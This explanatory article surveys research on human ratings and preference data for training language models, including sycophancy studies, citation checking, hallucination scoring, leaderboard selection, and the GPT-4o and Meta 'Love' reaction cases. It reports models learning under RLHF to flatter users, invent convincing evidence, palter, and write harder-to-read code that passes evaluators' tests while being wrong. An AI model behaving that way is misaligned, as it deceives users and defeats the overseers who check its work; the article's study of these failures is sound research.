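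In a March 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues studied conditions closer to those of a real user. They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the writer's actions. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

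In all three, participants rated the endorsing replies higher in quality, by roughly 9 to 15 percent. They also became more convinced they were in the right, by 62, 43 and 25 percent, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 percent. Both of these effects were smallest in the live chat, where people knew the conflict first-hand. Some participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest".

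These experiments show that participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, including in disputes where most outsiders thought they were wrong. But the experiments concern advice, where nobody can look up the right answer. The first two used the Reddit community's verdict as the standard, and the third had no independent finding on who had been right, so some of the endorsing replies may have been fair. There was also no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

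It is less clear whether this preference is common in the ratings that developers train on. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three collections: votes from Chatbot Arena; HH-RLHF, the Anthropic ratings that Sharma and Tong's team took its pairs from; and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The study used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In tests, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92 percent of the time.

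Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when the user was factually right than when the user was morally wrong, as a developer would want. Chatbot Arena, whose voters are site visitors rather than recruited annotators, had the opposite pattern. This fits Cheng and colleagues' result, though the collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that preference data can reward flattery for particular kinds of claims and raters, but does not teach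 it in all cases.

### Order and first impressions

An answer's position on the screen can affect whether it wins, although position has nothing to do with accuracy. Recent measurements of this effect come from language models acting as judges, and people may be more or less prone to it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier study in which models chose between texts shown in both orders, and found that the order decided a median of 40 percent of the choices. The usual precaution, which works for both people and models, is to show each pair in both orders or choose the order at random.

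Showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results makes the comparison fair but doesn't recover the judge's real preference. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first answer 40 percent of the time, and otherwise prefers A to B in 80 percent of cases. A wins 88 percent of the time when shown first (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) and 48 percent when shown second (0.6 × 0.8). The average is 68 percent, so A still wins overall, but less often than the 80 percent it would win if order had no effect.

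A bad first impression can also lower a response's ratings on unrelated criteria. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some responses that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. The researchers suspect that raters decided early on that a response was bad and then found errors to match. A good first impression could similarly lead raters to miss errors.

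The order of the questions on the form also affects ratings. When raters had to check for a list of specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected those errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Asking about accuracy first may make an overall score more sensitive to it, but only for the errors that raters find.

### When style is part of a good answer

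Raters can have good reasons to prefer confidence, structure and warmth. Numbered steps help someone who is repairing a tap with one hand and holding a phone in the other. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis may take in more from a kind reply than a blunt one, and someone choosing between two train routes is better off with a clear recommendation than a list of doubts. If the rating is supposed to measure judged helpfulness, it should reflect these preferences.

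A rater's preference for a style helps measure accuracy only when answers in that style are more likely to be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It sounds confident in 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and hedges in the other 20, of which 4 are right. A rater who accepts every confident answer and rejects every hedged one, without checking anything, will judge 92 of the 100 correctly and catch 16 of the 20 errors. Now suppose the model gives the same 100 answers but sounds confident in all of them. The same rater will accept everything, judge 80 correctly and catch no errors.

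In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a hidden instruction determined how confident the model sounded, regardless of what information it had, so that confidence was no guide to accuracy. Formatting is a similarly poor guide, because a model can put headings on any answer. Citations that nobody opens are a poor guide too. Even a style that usually accompanies accuracy may stop doing so once a model has learned to use it because it raises ratings.

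Warmth is easier to defend, because a model can be kind while disagreeing. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm tone did not significantly affect how highly participants rated a reply's quality, but taking their side did. Arena's voters favoured positive answers, but nobody had varied tone separately from content, so the positive answers may often have been ones that agreed with the user or did what the user asked.

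A developer can test whether a model's confidence is a useful clue to its accuracy by having someone fact-check a few hundred randomly chosen answers and comparing the error rates of the confident and hedged ones. If the rates are about the same, a rater's preference for confident answers is no evidence that those answers are true.

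## Helpful is not the same as true: judged usefulness against checked accuracy

After a fact-check like that, the developer has two marks for each answer, one for how helpful raters found it and one for whether its claims are true. The marks can combine in four ways, and the table gives an awkward example of each.

| | Accurate | Not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | "George W. Bush, I think. He left in January 2009, but check the exact day." | "To turn Celsius into Fahrenheit, double it and add 30." |
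| Not helpful | Well-sourced sentences about biological evolution, in reply to a question about society | "I don't know", from a model that gives the right answer to a reworded question |

The rule of doubling a Celsius temperature and adding 30 is wrong, since it converts 20 degrees Celsius to 70 Fahrenheit instead of 68. It is still useful for deciding whether to take a coat. For someone setting an oven to 200 Celsius, it gives 430 instead of 392, and that person may not notice the error until the cake has burned.

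In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat replied with sentences about biological evolution copied from web pages, which matched their sources but did not answer the question.

"I don't know" is a hard reply to rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, although his birthday is in autumn. "I don't know" would have been accurate, but a rater might well have marked it unhelpful because it gives no date. Even so, a user with no date is better off than one with a wrong date. "Sometime in autumn" would have been better still. A rater who sees only "I don't know" can't tell whether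 the model lacks the fact or would have given it if the question had been worded differently.

### Checking accuracy on its own

An answer key is the simplest way to measure accuracy separately from usefulness. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short factual questions, and a grader compares each reply with the stored answer. Few real requests are like these. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations between the public and chatbots that can search the web, and found that only 19.3 percent of requests were for a simple fact. The others included requests for recommendations, explanations and analysis. Even when there is a key, the grader is often a language model, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes accept wrong answers.

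Experts can review answers to questions that have no answer key, provided the rating form separates accuracy from quality. But their time is expensive, and a single judgment of a long answer doesn't show where the errors are.

Another approach is to split the answer into single claims and check each against a source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *FActScore*, which checked biographies against Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its claims that the source supports.

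In an example printed by Liu and colleagues, a search engine answered a question about the latest discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope in three sentences, which contain five claims.

| Claim | Sentence | True? | Does its citation support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb's purpose includes looking into the dusty clouds where stars form | 1 | Yes | No citation |
| Webb took the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system | 2 | No | No |
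| Webb has photographed the Pillars of Creation | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The Pillars are in the Eagle Nebula | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Webb will study the next object to arrive from outside the solar system | 3 | Yes, as a plan | Yes |

A telescope in Chile had taken an image of a planet outside our solar system in 2004, years before Webb's launch. On the page cited in the answer, NASA announced only that Webb had confirmed its first such planet.

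Four of the five claims (80 percent) are true, and three (60 percent) have a citation that supports them. Liu and colleagues instead counted whole sentences and asked whether the citations fully supported each one. Only the third sentence passes, so the answer scores 33 percent. Also, only 33 percent of its citations support their sentences, because the page about the Pillars covers only half of the second sentence and no other page covers the rest. A single label for the whole answer would be "incorrect".

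The score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. The checker could split the false claim into a true one, that Webb has photographed a planet outside the solar system, and a false one, that no telescope had done so before. The same answer would then have five true claims out of six, or 83 percent. Liu and colleagues kept to sentences because linguists have no clear definition of a claim.

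A checker that counts only the share of true claims will reward a model for writing very little. A reply that mentioned only the Pillars of Creation would score 100 percent. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, therefore added a target, *K*, for the number of true claims a user would want. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *P* is the share of claims that are supported, then

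R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With *K* set to 5, the answer about Webb has a *P* of 0.8 and an *R* of 0.8, so it scores 0.8. The one-claim reply has a *P* of 1 but an *R* of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. Somebody has to choose *K*, and that choice is a judgement about what users find helpful, so the score no longer measures accuracy alone.

### SAFE and the crowd

The same paper by Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, an automated checker. A language model splits an answer into claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, searches Google and decides whether the results support the claim. The researchers ran it on about 16,000 claims that crowd workers had already labelled for *FActScore*.

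SAFE and the crowd disagreed on 28 percent of the claims. When the researchers re-examined 100 of these disagreements, they judged SAFE right on 76, the crowd right on 19, and neither right on 5. If that sample was typical, SAFE was right and the crowd wrong on about 21 percent of all claims, and the reverse was true on about 5 percent. Anyone who used the crowd's labels as ground truth would have counted all of these claims as SAFE's errors.

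This result doesn't mean that language models are better fact-checkers than people in general. The crowd workers had only Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web, so better sources account for part of the gap. The researchers also examined only cases where SAFE and the crowd disagreed, and the two may have made the same mistakes in the other 72 percent.

### Citations and perceived usefulness

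Citations are supposed to let ordinary users do some of this checking themselves. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues tested how well that worked by putting 1,450 queries to four search engines that wrote answers with citations. They screened and trained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who first rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that an answer was helpful and informative, then compared its sentences with the pages it cited.

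| System | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

The same workers who rated the answers' helpfulness at 4.50 on average then found full support for only about half of the sentences. Their judgements were reasonably consistent, matching more than 82 percent of the time when three people checked the same answer. They could recognise an unsupported statement once they had the page in front of them and one sentence to judge. But they had rated helpfulness before checking the sentences, so the ratings couldn't reflect what they found.

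This is the most useful evidence on whether raters can tell true from false. Many can when they have a source and a narrow question, but they don't do it automatically when judging how helpful an answer is. That also fits the overall scores Hosking and colleagues collected, in which factual errors carried little weight.

Across the four systems, the share of citations that supported their sentences had a correlation of −0.96 with perceived usefulness. This figure is not decisive, because it is based on only four averages. For the share of sentences with full support, the correlation is only −0.53, and among the three systems other than YouChat, those rated more useful had a larger share of fully supported sentences. The averages also do not show that, within one system, the answers people found more helpful had worse citations.

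Liu and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources. A copied sentence nearly always matches the page it came from, but it may have little to do with the question, as the reply about evolution shows. A system that strays from its sources can write a more relevant answer that those sources support less well.

An unsupported sentence may still be true. YouChat's 11.1 percent mostly reflects missing citations. The researchers stress that they measured whether a reader could verify a statement, not whether it was correct.

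### Irrelevant citations in Search Arena

Raters in the 2023 study gave absolute scores. In Search Arena, people compare two answers to their own questions, so their votes show more directly whether citations help an answer win. Miroyan and colleagues collected more than 12,000 of these votes between March and May 2025 from users in 136 countries. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation, as Arena does for style.

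Answers with more citations tended to win. To test whether the content of the citations mattered, the researchers had a language model split answers from about 800 conversations into claims, read the cited pages and label each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. On the study's scale, an answer one unit ahead in either kind would win about 57 percent of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

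The simplest reading is that voters reward answers for having citations and rarely check them, but there are several reasons to doubt it. A language model assigned the labels, and some of the pages it called "irrelevant" were close to the subject but didn't quite support the inference the answer drew. A voter could open such a page and still miss the problem. Longer answers also tend to contain more claims with citations of both kinds, so part of each weight may reflect a general preference for length. Finally, the results are correlations, since nobody added or removed citations to see whether votes changed.

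Voters' preferences among sources are also a poor guide to reliability. Answers that cited social media or community blogs did slightly better than others, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. These preferences can be sensible, since an encyclopedia article may be out of date for a question about last night's match. In one example, the voter preferred an answer that cited a sports news page.

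Another experiment gives a more favourable picture of voters. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. Overall, 143 votes went to the version with search, 156 went to the version without it, and 245 were ties. But on factual lookups, voters preferred the version with search by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Since search should make such answers more accurate, voters may have been responding to accuracy, or they may just have liked the precise dates and figures that the version with search supplied more often.

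### Researchers with access to the sources

Raters who know a subject and can open the cited papers should be harder to impress. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyses two collections of scientific questions where the raters had access to the sources. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons judged by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA supplied 169 judged by people who had doctorates or were working towards them.

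The analysis separates how many citations an answer has from how varied they are. Variety is the entropy of the citations:

variety = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum runs over all its sources. Four citations to four different papers have a variety of 2, as do eight citations with two to each of four papers. Four citations to the same paper have a variety of 0.

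The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when it leads by one standard deviation on one feature and the other features are equal.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations missing from the reference list, or the reverse | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

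Researchers seem to want fewer citations, while the public seems to want more. Expertise could explain the difference, since someone who knows a field may see four references after a commonplace statement as clutter, while an outsider sees thoroughness. Access to the papers could also explain it, since a rater who opens a page and finds nothing relevant has reason to mark the answer down. The raters in Hou and colleagues' data had both, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Raters with access also don't necessarily use it, and Hou and colleagues warn that experts take shortcuts when judging citations. Raters don't need to open a source or know the field to notice that citation 7 has no entry in the reference list.

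Part of the conflict may come from how the studies calculated the effect of citations. Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of more citations when variety stays the same, which mostly means citing the same papers again. Miroyan and colleagues describe their count as the number of cited sources, and adding a source usually raises variety too. An answer ahead by one standard deviation on both citation count and variety would gain roughly 5 points (11.7 − 6.5) in the *ResearchQA* data and lose about 2 in SciArena. So at least one group of experts may have liked additional sources as much as the public did.

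The task also matters. In SciArena, both models in a pair worked from the same retrieved papers, so an extra citation was less likely to add something new. The subject also affects how much people want citations. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences should have a citation. People chose medical sentences more often than those from any other category they were paired with, and 76 percent of the time when the alternative was a vaguely worded sentence.

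The task and the method of counting can therefore explain some of the difference, and it's unclear how much is due to expertise or access to the sources. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether citations supported the claims, so their expert raters might also have rewarded irrelevant citations, which was the more worrying result in Search Arena. Researchers could test both questions by giving the same answers to experts and non-experts, letting half of each group open the sources, and swapping some of the supporting citations for irrelevant ones.

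### Automated checkers after SAFE

*Search Arena* labels claims much as SAFE does, except that the model checks each claim against the page the answer cited instead of searching for evidence. Miroyan and colleagues labelled only about 800 of their 24,069 conversations this way because the pages were difficult to fetch and the model calls were expensive. Checking every claim in every answer was therefore still impractical for them in 2025, though a developer could check a sample or use such a checker to flag answers for people to review.

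A language model without access to the sources is a much weaker check. Hou and colleagues had four LLM judges compare the *ResearchQA* answers, then altered one answer's reference list but not its text. Changing the publication years or shuffling the words in the titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. When they swapped the web addresses so that titles led to the wrong papers, preference fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

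For a reader trying to verify a claim, a link to the wrong paper is worse than a wrong year. The judges couldn't open links, so they could react only to how the list looked. Even on appearance, all four penalised a wrong year in the past more than a year in the future, although a future year can't be right. A developer who relies on an automated accuracy check therefore needs to know whether the judging model opened the sources or only read the answer.

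### The score for "I don't know"

A checker that counts true and false claims still needs a rule for answers that make no claim. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that guesses a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues point out that under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". WildBench was the exception, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented claims.

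OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the same work, shows how misleading accuracy alone can be. The figures are for SimpleQA.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scores 2 points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. If each wrong answer lost a full point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51.

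The size of the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If the penalty is *c* and the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)c

This is zero when *p* = *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 3 makes the break-even confidence 75 percent: a model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70 percent sure expects −0.2 and should abstain. A penalty of 1 puts the line at 50 percent, and a penalty of 9 at 90 percent. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.)

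No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because a wrong dose could kill someone while a wrong guess in a pub quiz does little harm. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust. A tester can then repeat the questions with different penalties and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, keeps this proposal.

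The rule has limits. With a penalty of 1, both models in the SimpleQA example would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time, which would have made them useless. The researchers also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every reply. "Sometime in autumn" is a partial answer to a question about a birthday, and an answer about mobile phones may be wrong only because the user meant landlines.

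A penalty also works only if the grader finds the errors. Suppose human raters give 1 point to every answer they accept, 0 to "I don't know" and −3 to every error they notice. If they notice every error, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 75 percent. If they notice a fifth of the errors, as in the invented thumbs example, even an answer that is certain to be wrong has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so answering always scores better on average than abstaining.

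The penalty would have to be 19 points to bring the break-even point back to 75 percent confidence. At 75 percent, raters accept 95 percent of the answers, including the errors they miss, and catch errors in the other 5 percent, so the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. But the model would also lose 19 points whenever a rater wrongly rejected a true answer. If many raters did this, the model would score best by saying "I don't know" even when its answer would have been right.

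## Training a model to raise its ratings

If a model learns to say "I don't know" because raters reject true answers, it has adapted to the raters rather than the facts. The same can happen with any rating that developers train on, which puts in doubt the fourth premise, that a rating keeps its meaning when developers train a model to raise it.

### What a high rating is worth

Suppose that an answer's rating is the sum of how true it is and how persuasive it is, with each measured from the average answer:

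rating = truth + persuasiveness

Truth has a variance of 1, persuasiveness has a variance of 4, and the two are independent. Raters in this example do reward truth, point for point. But answers differ more in persuasiveness, which accounts for four fifths of the variance in ratings. Only a fifth of a high rating therefore comes from truth, on average:

expected truth = rating × 1 / (1 + 4)

An answer rated 3 above average has an expected truth of 0.6 and an expected persuasiveness of 2.4. Picking it is still better than picking at random, but it is much less accurate than one would expect from its rating.

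The formula assumes that the two qualities are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If extreme persuasiveness were much more common than a normal distribution predicts, the very highest ratings would come almost entirely from persuasiveness. If more persuasive answers tend to be less true, with a correlation of −0.5, the expected truth of the answer rated 3 falls from 0.6 to zero. With a stronger negative correlation, highly rated answers would tend to be less true than average. With a correlation of +0.5, the expected truth of the answer rated 3 would be 0.86.

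The formula also assumes that the answers come from the same source as before, which is no longer true once a developer trains the model. Suppose the model learns to make every answer 2 points more persuasive and no truer. The average rating rises by 2, so an answer rated 3 is now only 1 point above average. Its expected truth falls from 0.6 to 0.2, even though the raters judge exactly as they did before.

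### Choosing the best of several models

Developers can select for high ratings without any training by entering several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishing only the best score. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Arena let a few companies test this way and did not require them to publish every result.

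Part of the advantage is luck. If a company enters 27 identical models and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance gives each score a standard error of about 6 points on the chess rating scale. The best of the 27 scores will be about 13 points too high on average.

Testing versions that differ gives a larger advantage. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, keeping the best of ten versions added about 100 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the gain implies that the versions' ratings have a standard deviation of roughly 65 points. That is far more than chance would produce with 3,000 votes each, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the versions. Testing the winner again with new votes would remove the part of the gain due to luck but not the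 part due to voters' preference. That preference may be mostly for persuasiveness, as in the formula.

The companies that test most also collect the most data to train on. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together accounted for 29.7 percent. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent lifted its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena's prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The paper treats this as a sign of overfitting to Arena, but the win rate alone doesn't establish that, because training on real users' questions could also make a model better at answering them.

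Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and entered private versions of its own to measure the effect. They disclose this and accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before release. Their main proposal is for Arena to permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. They also want a public limit on private testing and suggest three versions at a time.

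### Wrong answers that convince more people

Researchers need tasks with known answers to find out whether training weakens the link between approval and correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and compared people's verdicts with the right answers before and after training.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined which option was right. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

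For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they observed that people checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

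Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the arguments. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. Those judging passage questions had an incentive to try, because a correct verdict paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50.

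| | Passages, reward from verdicts | Passages, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. To compare false positives fairly, the researchers counted them only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first column, the evaluators' final error rate was 58.5 percent, higher than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

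The evaluators kept up their effort after training, using the full three minutes on passage questions as they had before and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so they had to rely on the argument for much of what they knew about it.

After training, the arguments for wrong options were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, with fewer of the small named functions that let a reader check one step at a time, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the official tests but failed the first test its evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the official tests but all of the evaluator's tests.

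For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger rise in false positives.

Both models were small, at 7 billion parameters, and the one used for the passages, Llama 2, dates from 2023. A stronger model would choose the wrong option less often, but it might also defend its wrong answers better. This experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

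### What the reward models could not see

The passage results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never saw the passage and scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. The model being trained saw only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess these openings, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent did not contain enough information to answer the question.

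A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the formula, the rating now depends only on persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model picked the same letter for about 98 percent of questions and argued for it whether or not it was correct.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With the reward from Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training as the reward rose. When they again hid the passages from the reward model and shortened them for the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The earlier fall in accuracy therefore depended partly on the old model or its prompts.

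Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. Even at 72 percent accuracy, 28 percent of the answers are wrong, and nobody measured whether those had become more convincing. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had a milder fault that cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since real raters often can't check long sources either. Their critics object that the paper never mentions this limit. The reply is partly persuasive, because workers with 38 seconds per query are in much the same position as a reward model that has never seen the passage. But in the experiment the model can't find the answer either, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when a developer supplies the documents. The increases in false positives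 are best read as showing what can happen when training doesn't reward accuracy, not what RLHF usually does.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses received the top rating of 5, an increase of 48 percent. On a test about selling products, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The increases were smaller on a test about politics, at about 4 to 10 percent. Paltering is hard for both raters and fact-checkers to catch, because every claim in a misleading answer can be true.

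### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can teach a model to mislead. They note that this has already happened in products whose developers trained on users' feedback, which gives a model more direct access than paid ratings do to the people whose approval it is trained to win.

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled it out on April 24 and 25. By April 27 the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

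OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two public explanations, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, from May 2, describes several changes that OpenAI had combined, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs feedback probably amplified the shift.

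Neither explanation reports the result of training the same model without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much the signal contributed to the sycophancy. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's decision to launch the update is stronger evidence about ratings, because two kinds of human judgement disagreed. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

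An A/B test of this kind could hardly have caught the problem. If a model learns to flatter because users reward flattery, asking similar users whether they like the result measures the same preference again. The testers had an independent standard because they compared the model's behaviour with how OpenAI had said it should behave.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models earlier, and describe known limitations when it releases updates. It said it would put heavy weight on long-term satisfaction when using feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

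### Training on Love reactions

Two months later, Han and colleagues at Meta reported training three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to user reactions, and testing all three on real users. OpenAI's explanations include no such comparison.

The reaction was the heart-shaped "Love", which about 0.1 percent of messages receive. Han and colleagues chose it partly because it was more closely associated with new users coming back than thumbs-up was. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy chatbots may both click more hearts and return more often.

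Meta trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. Across ten earlier chatbots, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those ten to earn hearts, so the result shows how well the score tracked hearts before chatbots were trained to raise it.

For the new versions, Han and colleagues combined this score with a helpfulness score and a safety score. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

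| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent.

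Helpfulness and safety both got slightly worse after training, although Han and colleagues write in their summary that training maintained them. They describe the aggressive version's loss of helpfulness as 16 percent, which is hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 points is more informative, because it means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56 percent of the time.

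Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, because users often click one as they leave. The same habit distorted thumbs ratings on Meta's AI characters. The trained versions learned to say goodbye more often, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing.

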